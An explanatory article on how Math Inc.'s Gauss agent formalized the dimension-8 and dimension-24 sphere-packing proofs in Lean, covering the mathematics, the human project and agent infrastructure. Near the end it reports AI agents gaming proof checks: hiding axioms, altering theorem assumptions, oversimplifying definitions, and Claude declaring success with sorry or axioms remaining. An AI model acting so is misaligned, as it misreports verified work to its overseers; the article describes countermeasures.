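# How Math Inc.'s Gauss agent formalized the sphere-packing proofs in dimensions 8 and 24

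## The sphere-packing theorems and what it means to formalize them

Gauss is an AI agent, built by Math, Inc., that translates written mathematics into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In early 2026 it finished translating existing proofs of two theorems about the densest way to pack equal spheres, one in dimension 8 and one in dimension 24. The mathematician Maryna Viazovska had proved the first alone in 2016 and, within a week, the second with four colleagues. She received a Fields Medal in 2022. For dimension 8 Gauss worked from nearly two years of human preparation, and for dimension 24 it worked from the published paper.

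### The packing problem and the two theorems

The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In one dimension the balls are intervals and fill the whole line. In the plane the honeycomb arrangement of discs is best, with density π/√12, about 0.907. In three dimensions the answer is the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, with density π/√18, about 0.740. Johannes Kepler conjectured this in 1611, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998, with heavy use of computers. The same definitions apply in dimension 8, where a point is a list of eight real numbers, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and a ball is the set of points within a fixed distance of its centre.

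"Fraction of space" does need a definition, because space is infinite. Viazovska (2016), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, uses the standard one. Take a large ball of radius R around the origin and divide the volume of the packing inside it by the volume of the large ball:

Δ(R) = Vol(packing ∩ B(0, R)) / Vol(B(0, R))

This ratio may not converge as R grows, so the density is defined as its limit superior, roughly the highest value to which the ratio keeps returning. The sphere packing constant of a dimension is the supremum of the densities of all packings in that dimension, the smallest number that none of them exceeds.

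Finding the constant takes two steps. The first is to exhibit a good packing and compute its density, which gives a lower bound. The second, which is much harder, is to prove that no other arrangement is denser, including irregular ones that nobody could list. Viazovska did this for dimension 8, proving that the constant is π⁴/384, the density of the packing whose centres form the E8 lattice. In *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (2017), Henry Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Stephen Miller, Danylo Radchenko and Viazovska proved that the constant for dimension 24 is π¹²/12!, the density of the Leech lattice packing. They also proved that no other periodic packing (one that repeats under the shifts of some lattice) is as dense, apart from rescaled, rotated or reflected copies. The same uniqueness holds for E8. When Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*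 (2026) appeared, these were still the only solved dimensions above three.

### Working out the densities

A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of a fixed set of basis vectors, so it looks the same from each of its points. The density of a lattice packing is therefore the volume of one ball times the number of centres per unit volume. In an even dimension n, a ball of radius r has volume π^(n/2) rⁿ / (n/2)!.

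E8 consists of the points whose eight coordinates are either all integers or all halves of odd integers, and add up to an even number. Points with integer coordinates occur once per unit volume, and half of them have an even sum. The same goes for the points with half-odd coordinates. Together that makes one lattice point per unit volume. (Cohn gets the same count from a determinant in *A Conceptual Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*, a survey of the proofs.) The shortest nonzero vectors, such as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½), have length √2. Balls around neighbouring points touch when their radius is half of that, √2/2, and (√2/2)⁸ = 1/16. So

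density of E8 = (π⁴/4!) × (1/16) × 1 = π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537

The Leech lattice takes longer to write down, but the calculation needs only two facts about it. It too has one point per unit volume, and its shortest nonzero vectors have length 2, so the balls have radius 1:

density of the Leech lattice = (π¹²/12!) × 1²⁴ × 1 = π¹²/12! ≈ 0.00193

The best possible density falls exponentially with the dimension, and the Leech packing, which fills less than a fifth of one percent of space, is remarkably dense for dimension 24. It is denser than the best packing known in dimension 23, which has density 0.001905. In Cohn's table of dimensions 1 to 36, this is the only rise in the best known density from one dimension to the next.

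### How one function caps every packing

The upper bounds come from a method that Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It starts from a function f that assigns a real number to each point of n-dimensional space, and from the Fourier transform of f, written f̂, which gives the weight of each pure wave in f. Cohn and Elkies, in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, assume that f and f̂ die away fast enough at infinity for certain sums to converge, and they impose three conditions:

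1. f is not zero everywhere.
2. f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ 1.
3. f̂(t) ≥ 0 for every t.

Every packing in n dimensions then satisfies

density ≤ (f(0) / f̂(0)) × Vol(B(0, ½))

The radius is ½ because the theorem takes the centres to be at least 1 apart.

It seems odd that a single function could constrain infinitely many packings, most of them with no structure at all. The proof is short enough to give. Periodic packings come arbitrarily close to the greatest possible density, so it suffices to bound those. Take one with N balls in each repeating cell, let V be the volume of the cell, and let the centres be v₁, …, v_N together with their shifts by a lattice. Now add up f over the differences between centres, comparing each of the N centres in one cell with every centre in the packing. The Poisson summation formula is a standard identity that turns a sum of f over a lattice into a sum of f̂ over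 a companion lattice, the dual. Here it gives

Σⱼ,ₖ Σₓ f(x + vⱼ − vₖ) = (1/V) Σₜ f̂(t) · |Σⱼ exp(2πi⟨vⱼ, t⟩)|²

where x runs over the lattice and t over the dual.

On the left, two different centres are always at least 1 apart, so by condition 2 their term is zero or negative. Only the N terms that pair a centre with itself can be positive, so the left side is at most N·f(0). On the right, condition 3 and the square make every term zero or positive, so the right side is at least its t = 0 term, which is N²·f̂(0)/V. Together these bounds give N/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0). N/V is the number of balls per unit volume, so multiplying it by the volume of one ball gives the density. The inequality doesn't depend on the positions of the centres, so the same f bounds the density of every packing.

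This argument discards nearly all the terms of both sums, which weakens the bound for most choices of f. The bound equals the density of a lattice packing only if every discarded term is zero, so f must vanish at every nonzero point of the lattice and f̂ at every nonzero point of the dual lattice. Cohn and Elkies used a computer to find functions whose bounds were too high by a factor of only 1.000001 in dimension 8 and 1.0007071 in dimension 24, and they conjectured that functions with exact bounds existed. Mathematicians call these magic functions. Viazovska explicitly constructed one for dimension 8 using modular forms, a highly symmetric kind of function from number theory.

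### The factor of 16

The Cohn–Elkies bound above is for centres at least 1 apart, while the nearest points of E8 are √2 apart. Viazovska uses the lattice's scale, so her function g satisfies g(x) ≤ 0 for |x| ≥ √2. Its Fourier transform ĝ is nonnegative everywhere, and g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1. To apply the bound, she sets f(x) = g(√2·x), which gives f(x) ≤ 0 for |x| ≥ 1.

Shrinking leaves the value at the origin alone, so f(0) = 1. It does change f̂(0), which is the integral of f over all of space. Squeezing a function by a factor √2 in each of eight directions divides its integral by (√2)⁸ = 16, so f̂(0) = 1/16 and the ratio f(0)/f̂(0) is 16. The rest is arithmetic:

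Vol(B(0, ½)) = (π⁴/24) × (1/256) = π⁴/6144

density ≤ 16 × π⁴/6144 = π⁴/384

This is exactly the density of E8, so no packing in dimension 8 can beat it.

Without the rescaling one would get π⁴/6144, about 0.016, which cannot be an upper bound because E8's density is 16 times larger. In dimension 24, Cohn and colleagues avoid the rescaling by stating the theorem for any separation r. If f(0) = f̂(0) = 1 and f(x) ≤ 0 for |x| ≥ r, the density is at most the volume of a ball of radius r/2. For the Leech lattice r is 2, so the bound is π¹²/12!, the volume of a ball of radius 1.

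The step is easy to omit in prose. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), by the team that formalized the theorem, puts g directly into the formula for separation 1 and still gives π⁴/384 as the result. The team's online plan of the proof, *Sphere Packing in Lean*, has f(x) = g(x/√2), which stretches the function where Viazovska shrinks it. Neither slip does any harm, since a mathematician who knows the argument corrects it while reading, but a proof assistant does not make such corrections.

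### Lean, and what a formal proof consists of

Formalizing a theorem means translating its definitions, statement and proof into code that a proof assistant checks. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks each proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person writes the proof by hand, uses automated search or leaves the job to an AI system, so a reader who trusts the kernel does not need to trust the author.

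Here is one small statement twice, first without a proof and then with one:

```lean
example (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by sorry
example (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := ha.add hb
```

Both lines state that the sum of two even integers is even, which is needed to show that adding two points of E8 gives another point of E8. Everything before `:=` is the statement, and `ha` and `hb` name the assumptions that a and b are even. In the first line, `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. If the statement has a name, other proofs can already use it, so one person can work on a later step before anyone has finished an earlier one. In the second line, `ha.add hb` proves the statement by applying an existing lemma about even numbers to the two assumptions. A theorem is fully proved only when its code is sorry-free,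 meaning that neither the code nor anything it relies on contains `sorry`.

The lemma in the second line comes from mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalized mathematics, which volunteers maintain. Math, Inc. says it has about 2 million lines, written by more than 600 contributors since 2017. Anyone writing a new formalization can use anything in mathlib but has to formalize whatever else the proof needs.

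Definitions need as much care as proofs. Hariharan and colleagues define a sphere packing in Lean as a set of centres and a separation, bundled with proofs that the separation is positive and that distinct centres are at least that far apart. The balls come afterwards, with radius half the separation. (In the accompanying prose the half is missing, and neighbouring balls would overlap; the Lean code has it right.) Density and the sphere packing constant follow the textbook definitions, and the theorem for dimension 8 then fits on a line or two:

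```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
  SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

This covers the optimality of E8 but not its uniqueness. The kernel can confirm that the equality follows from the definitions, but human readers have to judge whether those definitions match what mathematicians mean by "packing" and "density".

People who formalize a long proof usually write a blueprint first, a human-readable plan that splits the proof into small linked statements and ties each to its Lean counterpart. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) calls this standard in the field. An entry can be as small as one lemma in the sphere-packing blueprint, which states that enlarging a packing and the surrounding region by the same factor c leaves the filled fraction unchanged. Its proof is a single line in which cᵈ cancels. Another entry, the claim that periodic packings reach the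 same supremum as packings in general, still has a note in place of its proof, telling contributors to state it in Lean and fill in the proof.

Formalizing a proof by hand is slow. Hales and 21 coauthors published their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2015, seventeen years after the original proof. Autoformalization is an attempt to avoid that delay by having an AI system translate the proof into a formal language.

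There was an obvious reason to formalize Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture, because it was extraordinarily hard for people to check. By contrast, a number of mathematicians understood Viazovska's proof within days. Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, writes that its correctness was never in doubt, and that the participants wanted to understand the result better and build libraries that later projects could use. A sorry-free proof does not by itself achieve either goal.

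### Timeline

- **March 2024.** Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, begin the project to formalize the dimension-8 proof.
- **13 June 2025.** The team opens its code to the public. The date is from the maintainers' own history, the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*.
- **By 29 January 2026.** Gauss has finished dimension 8. Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc., emails Hariharan that evening to ask for a meeting, and breaks the news the next morning.
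- **23 February 2026.** The dimension-8 result becomes public.
- **2 March 2026.** Math, Inc. announces dimension 24.

Hariharan and colleagues date the formal verification to February 2026, the month of the first announcement, but the dimension-8 run ended before the end of January.

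## What the mathematicians had prepared before Gauss began

Gauss started on dimension 8 with about 20,000 lines of Lean and a detailed blueprint by Sidharth Hariharan, Maryna Viazovska, Christopher Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee, Gareth Ma and Bhavik Mehta. The team had stated the main theorem, chosen a proof strategy and formalized much of the theory it needed, but several hard steps still had no Lean proof.

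### Who contributed what

The project began as a way for Hariharan, an undergraduate from Imperial College London, to learn the proof. He met Viazovska in November 2023 at a talk in Lausanne by Kevin Buzzard, who had introduced him to Lean. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint, at Buzzard's suggestion, as a more detailed version of her paper.

Birkbeck, Lee and Ma joined after she announced the project in May 2024. Birkbeck, a number theorist at the University of East Anglia who was already formalizing modular forms for mathlib, took on that part of the theory with Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley. Ma, an undergraduate at Warwick, developed nearly all the basic code about packings, according to the Lean community's history. Hariharan formalized the construction of the magic function for a master's project that Mehta supervised. The resulting thesis, *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension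 8* (Hariharan, 2025), explains many of the design choices.

Many entries in the March 2025 version of the blueprint, *Sphere Packing in Lean*, have full proofs, but the entry for the Poisson summation formula has only a reminder to fill one in. Where a proof should show that E8 has one point per unit volume, there is instead a complaint that "Lean hates me and EuclideanSpace is being annoying".

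### Packings as bundles of data

The structure `SpherePacking` leaves out the balls because Lean can construct them from the centres and separation when a proof needs them. Bundling the data lets a function take a whole packing as one argument, so the density of a packing `S` is written `S.density`. The density is defined with a limit superior, so no one has to prove convergence before using it.

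A periodic packing is the packing structure with a lattice added, so every lemma about packings applies to it. The E8 packing is a periodic packing with separation √2, whose lattice and set of centres are both E8. The team described E8 both by the condition on coordinates and as the integer combinations of eight explicit vectors, and proved that the two descriptions agree. The coordinate condition makes it easy to check whether a point is in the lattice, and the vectors give a basis.

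### The magic function from two eigenfunctions

The magic function g has to meet sign conditions on both g and ĝ. Controlling both at once is difficult, since a change to g in one place can alter ĝ everywhere. Viazovska therefore combined two functions that the Fourier transform preserves up to sign, a with â = a and b with b̂ = −b. Mathematicians call these eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues +1 and −1. They give

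g = (πi/8640)·a + (i/(240π))·b

ĝ = (πi/8640)·a − (i/(240π))·b

so passing from g to ĝ only flips one sign. (Both a and b take purely imaginary values, which is why the coefficients contain i.)

Each eigenfunction is a sum of integrals along paths in the upper half of the complex plane. The integrands combine modular forms with the factor exp(πi|x|²z). As a function of x this factor is a Gaussian, and its Fourier transform in dimension 8 is z⁻⁴ exp(πi|x|²·(−1/z)). The transform thus replaces z by −1/z, and modular forms have simple transformation rules under exactly that substitution. Two of the pieces of a show how this works:

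I₅ = −2 ∫ φ₀(−1/z) z² exp(πi|x|²z) dz, from 0 to i

I₆ = 2 ∫ φ₀(z) exp(πi|x|²z) dz, from i to i∞

Here φ₀ = (E₂E₄ − E₆)²/Δ, where E₂, E₄ and E₆ are Eisenstein series and Δ is the discriminant form. The Fourier transform of I₅ has z⁻² in place of z², and −1/z in place of z in the exponential. When we substitute w = −1/z, the powers cancel and the path from 0 to i becomes a path from i∞ to i. Reversing the path changes the sign and gives I₆. The transform swaps the other pieces of a in a similar way, so â = a. The pieces of b swap with a change of sign.

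The function g must also vanish at every nonzero point of E8. For |x| > √2 one can move the paths of integration and write a as

a(x) = −4 sin²(π|x|²/2) × (an integral)

and similarly for b. The squared length of every vector in E8 is an even integer, where the sine is zero. Because the sine is squared, these are double zeros, and g can touch zero at a lattice point without changing sign.

### Why the paths are rectangular

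Viazovska's paper gives only the endpoints of the paths for the integrals that make up a and b. This is enough on paper because, by Cauchy's theorem, two paths with the same endpoints give the same integral if the integrand is holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) in the region between them. A Lean definition, however, has to specify a path, and the choice affects how hard the later proofs are.

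Hariharan first tried a triangular path and bounded one integral that way. He then switched to the sides of rectangles, going from −1 up to −1 + i and across to i, because mathlib had a proof of Cauchy's theorem for rectangles. A general version of the theorem needs a precise notion of the inside of a closed curve. The Jordan curve theorem provides one, but nobody had formalized it in Lean. When Hariharan met Thomas Hales in March 2025, Hales first asked how the project would manage without it.

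With rectangles, Hariharan could prove the version needed for the double zeros, where the paths run up to infinity. He applied mathlib's theorem to taller and taller rectangles and showed that the integral along the top side tends to zero. Using rectangles meant bounding six integrals for each eigenfunction instead of four. In *Projects* (Monticone, 2025), a discussion thread for a workshop in Bologna that December, Tito Sacchi called some of the identities "quite painful" to prove. The definitions described the horizontal sides differently from the formal Cauchy theorem, so Sacchi needed an extra change of variables.

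The eigenfunction proof was a bigger problem. The substitution z → −1/z turns the straight sides into quarter-circles, so the proof needs Cauchy's theorem for a region between circular arcs and a square corner. In his thesis, Hariharan suggests approximating the arc by ever finer steps made of squares, but he expected that to be extremely hard to formalize. Circular paths would have made the eigenfunction proof easier but the double zeros harder. He chose straight paths to keep the double zeros easy, confident that a workaround for the eigenfunctions would be found.

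### An algebraic proof of the final inequalities

Once a and b have the right properties, the sign conditions on g and ĝ reduce to two inequalities in one variable t > 0:

F(it) + (18/π²)·G(it) > 0

F(it) − (18/π²)·G(it) < 0

Here F is (E₂E₄ − E₆)², and G is a polynomial in fourth powers of theta functions. Viazovska proved the inequalities with approximations and interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed upper and lower bounds on every number. The team used a later proof that needs no numerical analysis, from Lee's *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings* (2024).

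Both F and G are positive on the imaginary axis, which settles the inequality with the plus sign. For the other, Lee considers the ratio Q(t) = F(it)/G(it). It tends to 18/π² as t approaches 0, so it is enough to show that Q decreases as t grows. This comes down to showing that

L = (∂F)·G − F·(∂G)

is positive, where ∂ is the Serre derivative, an adjusted derivative that takes modular forms to modular forms. Applying it to L gives a sum of products that are all positive on the imaginary axis. A lemma then carries the positivity back from ∂L to L, given that the first Fourier coefficient of L is positive.

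The March 2025 blueprint reverses the inequality that contains the minus sign, stating it as greater than zero, and Hariharan and colleagues repeat the error in an equivalent form. The reversed inequality is false because F/G tends to 0 as t grows. The blueprint's proof establishes the correct inequality, but anyone who copied the printed statement into Lean would have been trying to prove a false one.

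The team also chose Lee's proof because it gave them a reason to develop the theory of quasimodular forms in Lean. Quasimodular forms are close relatives of modular forms, such as E₂ and the derivatives of modular forms. The library would be useful beyond this theorem.

### Counting modular forms without contour integrals

Many steps in the proof are identities between modular forms. Mathematicians usually prove such an identity by showing that both sides belong to the same small vector space and then comparing a few coefficients. This requires the dimension formula, which gives the size of the space for each weight (a number that describes how a form transforms). A standard proof of the formula uses an integral around the boundary of a region in the upper half-plane, and mathlib lacked the tools for that.

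The team found another route, for which Birkbeck and David Loeffler proved key ingredients. It starts from the fact that no nonzero modular form has negative weight, which follows from the maximum modulus principle, a theorem about where a holomorphic function can be largest. A cusp form is a modular form whose constant term is zero. Because the discriminant Δ has weight 12 and is never zero in the upper half-plane, dividing a cusp form by Δ gives a modular form whose weight is lower by 12. For a cusp form of weight 4, the result would have weight −8, so the cusp form must be zero. Any form of weight 4 becomes a cusp form after one subtracts a multiple of E₄, so every form of weight 4 is a multiple of E₄, and the space of these forms has dimension 1. Higher weights follow by repeated division, and weight 2 takes a separate argument.

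The same trick proves the identity Δ = (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728. With q = exp(2πiz), the two series start E₄ = 1 + 240q and E₆ = 1 − 504q, so

E₄³ − E₆² = (1 + 720q + …) − (1 − 1008q + …) = 1728q + …

The constant terms cancel, which leaves a cusp form of weight 12. Dividing it by Δ gives a form of weight 0, which must be a constant. Since Δ starts with q, the constant is 1728.

### Two new tactics

A tactic is a command that builds part of a Lean proof automatically. The existing tactic `norm_num` handles arithmetic with integers and fractions well, but it could not prove that (1 + i)(1 + i·i·i) = 2. Hariharan, Heather Macbeth and Yunzhou Xie wrote `norm_numI`, which breaks such an expression into its real and imaginary parts, passes each part to `norm_num` and recombines the results. Macbeth wrote the skeleton, and Hariharan and Xie filled it in.

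The team also wrote `tendsto_cont`, a tactic for limits. Once the limits of E₂, E₄ and E₆ have been proved in Lean, it can work out the limit of a polynomial in these functions. The two tactics add no new mathematical ideas, but they save the person formalizing the proof from writing out many calculations that a reader does at a glance. Hariharan needed thirteen auxiliary lemmas for one bound on modular forms.

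### What was still missing

In January 2026 these parts of the proof were still open in the public project:

- Nobody had formally proved that â = a or b̂ = −b. Besides the quarter-circles, there was trouble where the path touches the real line, because modular forms have no values there. The integrands do tend to zero at that point, since the path meets the line vertically, but Lean needed a proof that used this fact.
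- The final inequalities were incomplete. Lee had built most of the machinery, but their proofs were still to come in a pull request.
- The Cohn–Elkies bound uses Poisson summation over a lattice in eight dimensions, and mathlib had the formula only for sums over the integers.
- The team still had to show that a and b are Schwartz functions, meaning that they and all their derivatives die away faster than any power of the distance. Viazovska's paper treats them as functions of the length of x, and Hariharan found the step from there to eight dimensions "highly nontrivial". A ready-made result in mathlib did not apply, because it requires decay on the whole real line and the team's bounds worked only for nonnegative inputs.
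- The double-zeros formula was in an unmerged pull request, and some of its prerequisites were missing.

The team discussed these problems at weekly "packathons", held at Carnegie Mellon University and online. On 26 January, three days before Jesse Han's email, Hariharan posted the proposed topics for the next session in *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* (Hariharan, 2025), a thread he had started in October. The topics were Poisson summation, the equality of the periodic and general packing constants, and integrability (proving that the integrals in the argument converge).

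### Help from other AI systems

The team had already been using AI for some months. In October 2025 the company Harmonic contacted them, and its system Aristotle soon produced several pull requests, most of which Pietro Monticone submitted. Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT, joined after the December workshop. Freer had written a set of Lean instructions, or "skills", for Anthropic's Claude, and made 36 pull requests within a few weeks. The maintainers had merged 16 of them by the time they wrote their history of the project.

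In January Birkbeck and Hariharan also tried "vibe proving", in which a person directs general-purpose models instead of writing all the Lean code. Birkbeck used Claude Code with Freer's skills to prove a version of the residue theorem, a standard tool for evaluating complex integrals. Hariharan used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini and GPT 5.2 to prove that the periodic packing constant equals the general one in every dimension.

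The organizers of the Bologna workshop and the team had also planned an autoformalization challenge. Each AI system would receive written proofs for three tasks, on modular forms, the magic function and the inequalities, along with the project's code, mathlib and a time limit. To keep the test fair, the team wanted to run the models itself. Only one company was interested and able to take part on those terms, so the team postponed the challenge. It would have compared several systems on the same material, which the Gauss run did not do.

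Gauss had already worked on the project before the final run. In autumn 2025, Math, Inc. told the team that an earlier version had filled 30 sorrys, including one for a version of a contour integral that had held them up for months. The company submitted some of these results as pull requests and then went quiet. Hariharan and colleagues credit people with all the Lean definitions and theorem statements they reproduce from before the final run, but AI systems probably wrote some of the 20,000 lines around them.

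## How Gauss works, and what Math Inc. has not disclosed

Math, Inc. has published no technical paper on Gauss. Outsiders know about it from the company's September 2025 announcement, a few talks and interviews, and a discussion thread for Lean users, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025). Auguste Poiroux, a doctoral student in Lausanne who helped launch the company, answered questions in the thread. These sources describe the computing infrastructure and parts of the working method but do not name the language models behind Gauss. Most of them predate the stronger version that finished the sphere-packing proofs.

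Jesse Han, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, describes Gauss as an agent that moves between ordinary mathematical reasoning and Lean code, searches the literature, takes notes and runs the Lean compiler. The company adds that Gauss decided on its own when to search the literature during the dimension-24 run. Other formalization agents of the time worked in much the same way, so this account does little to explain what made Gauss different.

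### Copying a machine while it runs

In the September announcement, Math, Inc. described thousands of agents working at once, each with its own Lean runtime, a running copy of Lean that checks code on request. Together they used terabytes of memory. (If one Lean session with mathlib loaded takes 4 gigabytes, a thousand take 4 terabytes.) The agents worked in Trinity, software environments the company built with Morph Labs, a cloud-computing firm that Han also founded. The company also relied on Infinibranch, the technology behind Morph's cloud service.

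Infinibranch copies virtual machines. Morph's *Introducing Infinibranch* explains that a snapshot captures both a machine's disk and its memory, and that new machines can start from that state. Morph says this takes under 250 milliseconds, compared with two or three minutes to start a typical virtual machine. Its tutorial takes a snapshot while a script is adding one to a counter every five seconds, and in the copy the counter continues from the number it had reached.

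This could save a lot of time in Lean, where a fresh session has to load mathlib and the project's own files before it can check anything new. If an agent is halfway through a proof and has three possible next steps, the system could save the machine's state, start three copies and try one step in each without repeating the setup. It could then keep the copy in which the step worked and delete the others.

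Han (2025), in *The infrastructure for the singularity*, demonstrated the same pattern on a simpler task a few months before Gauss was announced. Several agents started from copies of one prepared machine and raced to get a server running. A short test identified the successful attempt, and the winning machine was used for the next stage. For a proof, Lean could serve as the test. Han gave no timings, and the demonstrations used early versions of Magi One, a model Morph was planning to train. No published source connects that model with Gauss.

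Gauss may search through a tree of partial proofs, as some people in the discussion thread inferred from the mention of Infinibranch. But Infinibranch's fast copying would also be useful without tree search. For example, the company could have used it to give a thousand agents identical machines, each for a different lemma.

### One cycle, from an open statement to a checked proof

Two openly described systems show in more detail how agents can formalize a long proof. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to a set of Lean tools. It solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoformBot, built at Meta, which formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements from 26 textbooks. In answers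 about Gauss's September 2025 run on the strong prime number theorem, Poiroux confirmed that Gauss used some of the same steps. It is a reasonable guess that Gauss uses the others too.

A blueprint records which results each proof uses, so a program can find statements that are ready for an agent to work on because everything they depend on is already in Lean. In AutoformBot, an orchestrator agent plans the work but never writes Lean. It turns a textbook into a graph of tasks, and a scheduler hands each task to worker agents when it is ready. Gauss also worked from a blueprint. Poiroux wrote that Gauss started mainly from the leaves of the graph, the statements that depend on nothing else in it, and that staff used the blueprint as their interface for guiding Gauss.

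The next step is to look for existing lemmas. Language models sometimes cite lemmas that do not exist, and a search tool helps prevent this. Numina-Lean-Agent can search mathlib using plain-language descriptions, and can query Lean for what remains to be proved at any line. Math, Inc. has not described Gauss's tools for searching mathlib, but they evidently missed some existing results. Hariharan and colleagues found that the dimension-8 code proves special cases of results already in mathlib, such as the Fourier transforms of Gaussians with particular variances.

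The agent then drafts a proof, often in ordinary language first. Liu and colleagues gave their system a tool that uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write an informal proof, check it and revise it, for up to 20 rounds. The system solved eleven of the twelve Putnam problems with the tool and four without it. This suggests that mixing informal and formal reasoning, as Han describes, helps an agent find proofs, although the evidence comes from a system other than Gauss and from competition problems.

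After drafting, the agent compiles the code, reads the errors and repairs the proof. The density calculation for E8 used the fact that (√2/2)⁸ = 1/16, which makes a small example (neither version comes from Gauss):

```lean
-- first attempt: Lean reports an error
example : (√2 / 2 : ℝ) ^ 8 = 1 / 16 := by
  ring

-- after repair
example : (√2 / 2 : ℝ) ^ 8 = 1 / 16 := by
  have h : (√2 : ℝ) ^ 2 = 2 := Real.sq_sqrt (by norm_num)
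  calc (√2 / 2 : ℝ) ^ 8 = (√2 ^ 2) ^ 4 / 2 ^ 8 := by ring
    _ = 1 / 16 := by rw [h]; norm_num
```

The tactic `ring` rearranges algebraic expressions, but it treats √2 as an unknown symbol. It stops at √2⁸/256 = 1/16, which the error message shows as the remaining goal. To repair the proof, the agent has to recognize that the missing fact is (√2)² = 2 and find the mathlib lemma for it, `Real.sq_sqrt`. Han's account confirms that Gauss runs the compiler as it works. Exactly how it uses the errors is a guess, but it is hard to see how an agent could finish a long Lean proof without some such loop of compiling and repairing.

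If repairs keep failing, the step may be too big. On the hardest Putnam problem, Numina-Lean-Agent repeatedly got stuck on one key lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model followed instructions less well as its input grew longer, so they gave the lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context, which worked. In longer projects, their system also revises the blueprint by adding missing lemmas or correcting false statements.

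In September 2025, when Gauss could not prove a statement, it stopped and explained why. Sometimes the Lean statement did not correctly formalize the informal one, the step was too big, or the informal statement was wrong. A mathematician then corrected the blueprint or added intermediate statements. Math, Inc. describes the later sphere-packing runs as automatic, so by then Gauss presumably broke large steps into smaller ones itself, but the company has not explained how.

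A misformalization can also survive because it is easy to prove. Jason Rute, a participant in the thread, gave this example:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and the theorem states that 0 < 1. The theorem is true but useless in a later proof about real numbers. Rute asked whether Gauss commits to the first version it can prove or keeps several candidates until a later step shows which is useful. Poiroux replied that bad lemmas had come up a few times, and that Gauss had sometimes skipped them and sometimes used them. He did not say whether Gauss can keep several candidates.

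Code that compiles still needs review. AutoformBot's workers sometimes got around the checks by hiding axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) deep in the code, changing a theorem's assumptions, or replacing a difficult object with an oversimplified definition. AutoformBot's reviewer agents inspect each contribution before it joins the main code. Staff checked Gauss's critical Lean statements by hand in September 2025. Whether Gauss also has reviewer agents is unknown.

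### OpenGauss

In March 2026 Math, Inc. released OpenGauss, a tool that anyone can install. It is a front end for other companies' coding agents, despite its name. It starts Claude Code by default, or OpenAI's Codex if the user prefers, sets up the Lean tools, and tracks the agents while they work. According to Math, Inc.'s documentation, *Open Gauss*, the proving and formalization behaviour "still comes from" lean4-skills, Cameron Freer's instructions for Claude. The front end was developed from hermes-agent, a program by Nous Research.

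OpenGauss has five main commands, and each passes the user's request to the workflow of the same name in Freer's *lean4 skills* (2025):

| Command | Starting point | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| `draft` | An informal claim | Writes Lean statements without full proofs |
| `prove` | An existing Lean statement | Works on the proof, pausing between cycles for the user |
| `autoprove` | An existing Lean statement | Works unattended until it finishes, gets stuck or reaches a limit |
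| `formalize` | An informal claim | Drafts statements, then proves them with the user's guidance |
| `autoformalize` | A written source | Extracts the claims, drafts statements and proves them unattended |

In each proving workflow, the agent plans, works on a `sorry`, saves a checkpoint, reviews the result, then replans or stops. For each `sorry` it searches mathlib, tries tactics and checks the outcome. The commands `prove` and `autoprove` may not change a theorem's statement, so an agent cannot make the theorem easier by adding an assumption. Freer (2025) introduced the first version in *Lean Skill for Claude Code*, partly to stop Claude from declaring success without recompiling, or while the code still contained `sorry` or new axioms.

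OpenGauss is not evidence of what Math, Inc. ran in January, because it came out weeks after the dimension-8 proof was finished, its proving method comes from an outside package, and the user chooses the model. Freer's package had been public since October 2025, so Math, Inc. could have used it for the sphere-packing runs, but the company has not said that it did.

### What remains undisclosed

Gauss received some of its funding from expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics), a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the project's paper, Poiroux thanks expMath for supporting "the development of Gauss", and Math, Inc. also thanks the program in the sphere-packing announcement. Neither acknowledgment gives an amount.

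Slides by the program's head, which the Topos Institute (2026) published that February, name Math, Inc. among four companies making "amazing progress" in 2025. But according to the slides, people had still checked and corrected the translations and worked out the proofs in detail by hand. The slides also list open challenges for large-scale autoformalization that share the aim of reducing human effort, such as making sure that the formal version means the same as the original.

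The main gaps in the public record are these:

- Math, Inc. has not named the language models. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Gauss is an "agent-based language model", a phrase that would fit a model trained by the company or a commercial model with tools around it.
- The company has not said whether it trained any model for Gauss. A question in the thread about the rewards used in training went unanswered. Poiroux did say that Gauss had not been trained on the human project to formalize the prime number theorem.
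- Nobody outside the company knows the search method, including how Gauss divides its agents among lemmas and how long it tries before giving up.
- There are no figures for compute or cost, only running times. Five days is 120,000 agent-hours with a thousand agents and 600,000 with five thousand. By comparison, Liu and colleagues budgeted about $50 for most Putnam problems and $1,000 for the hardest. Rammal and colleagues report the use of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, for each of their 26 textbooks.
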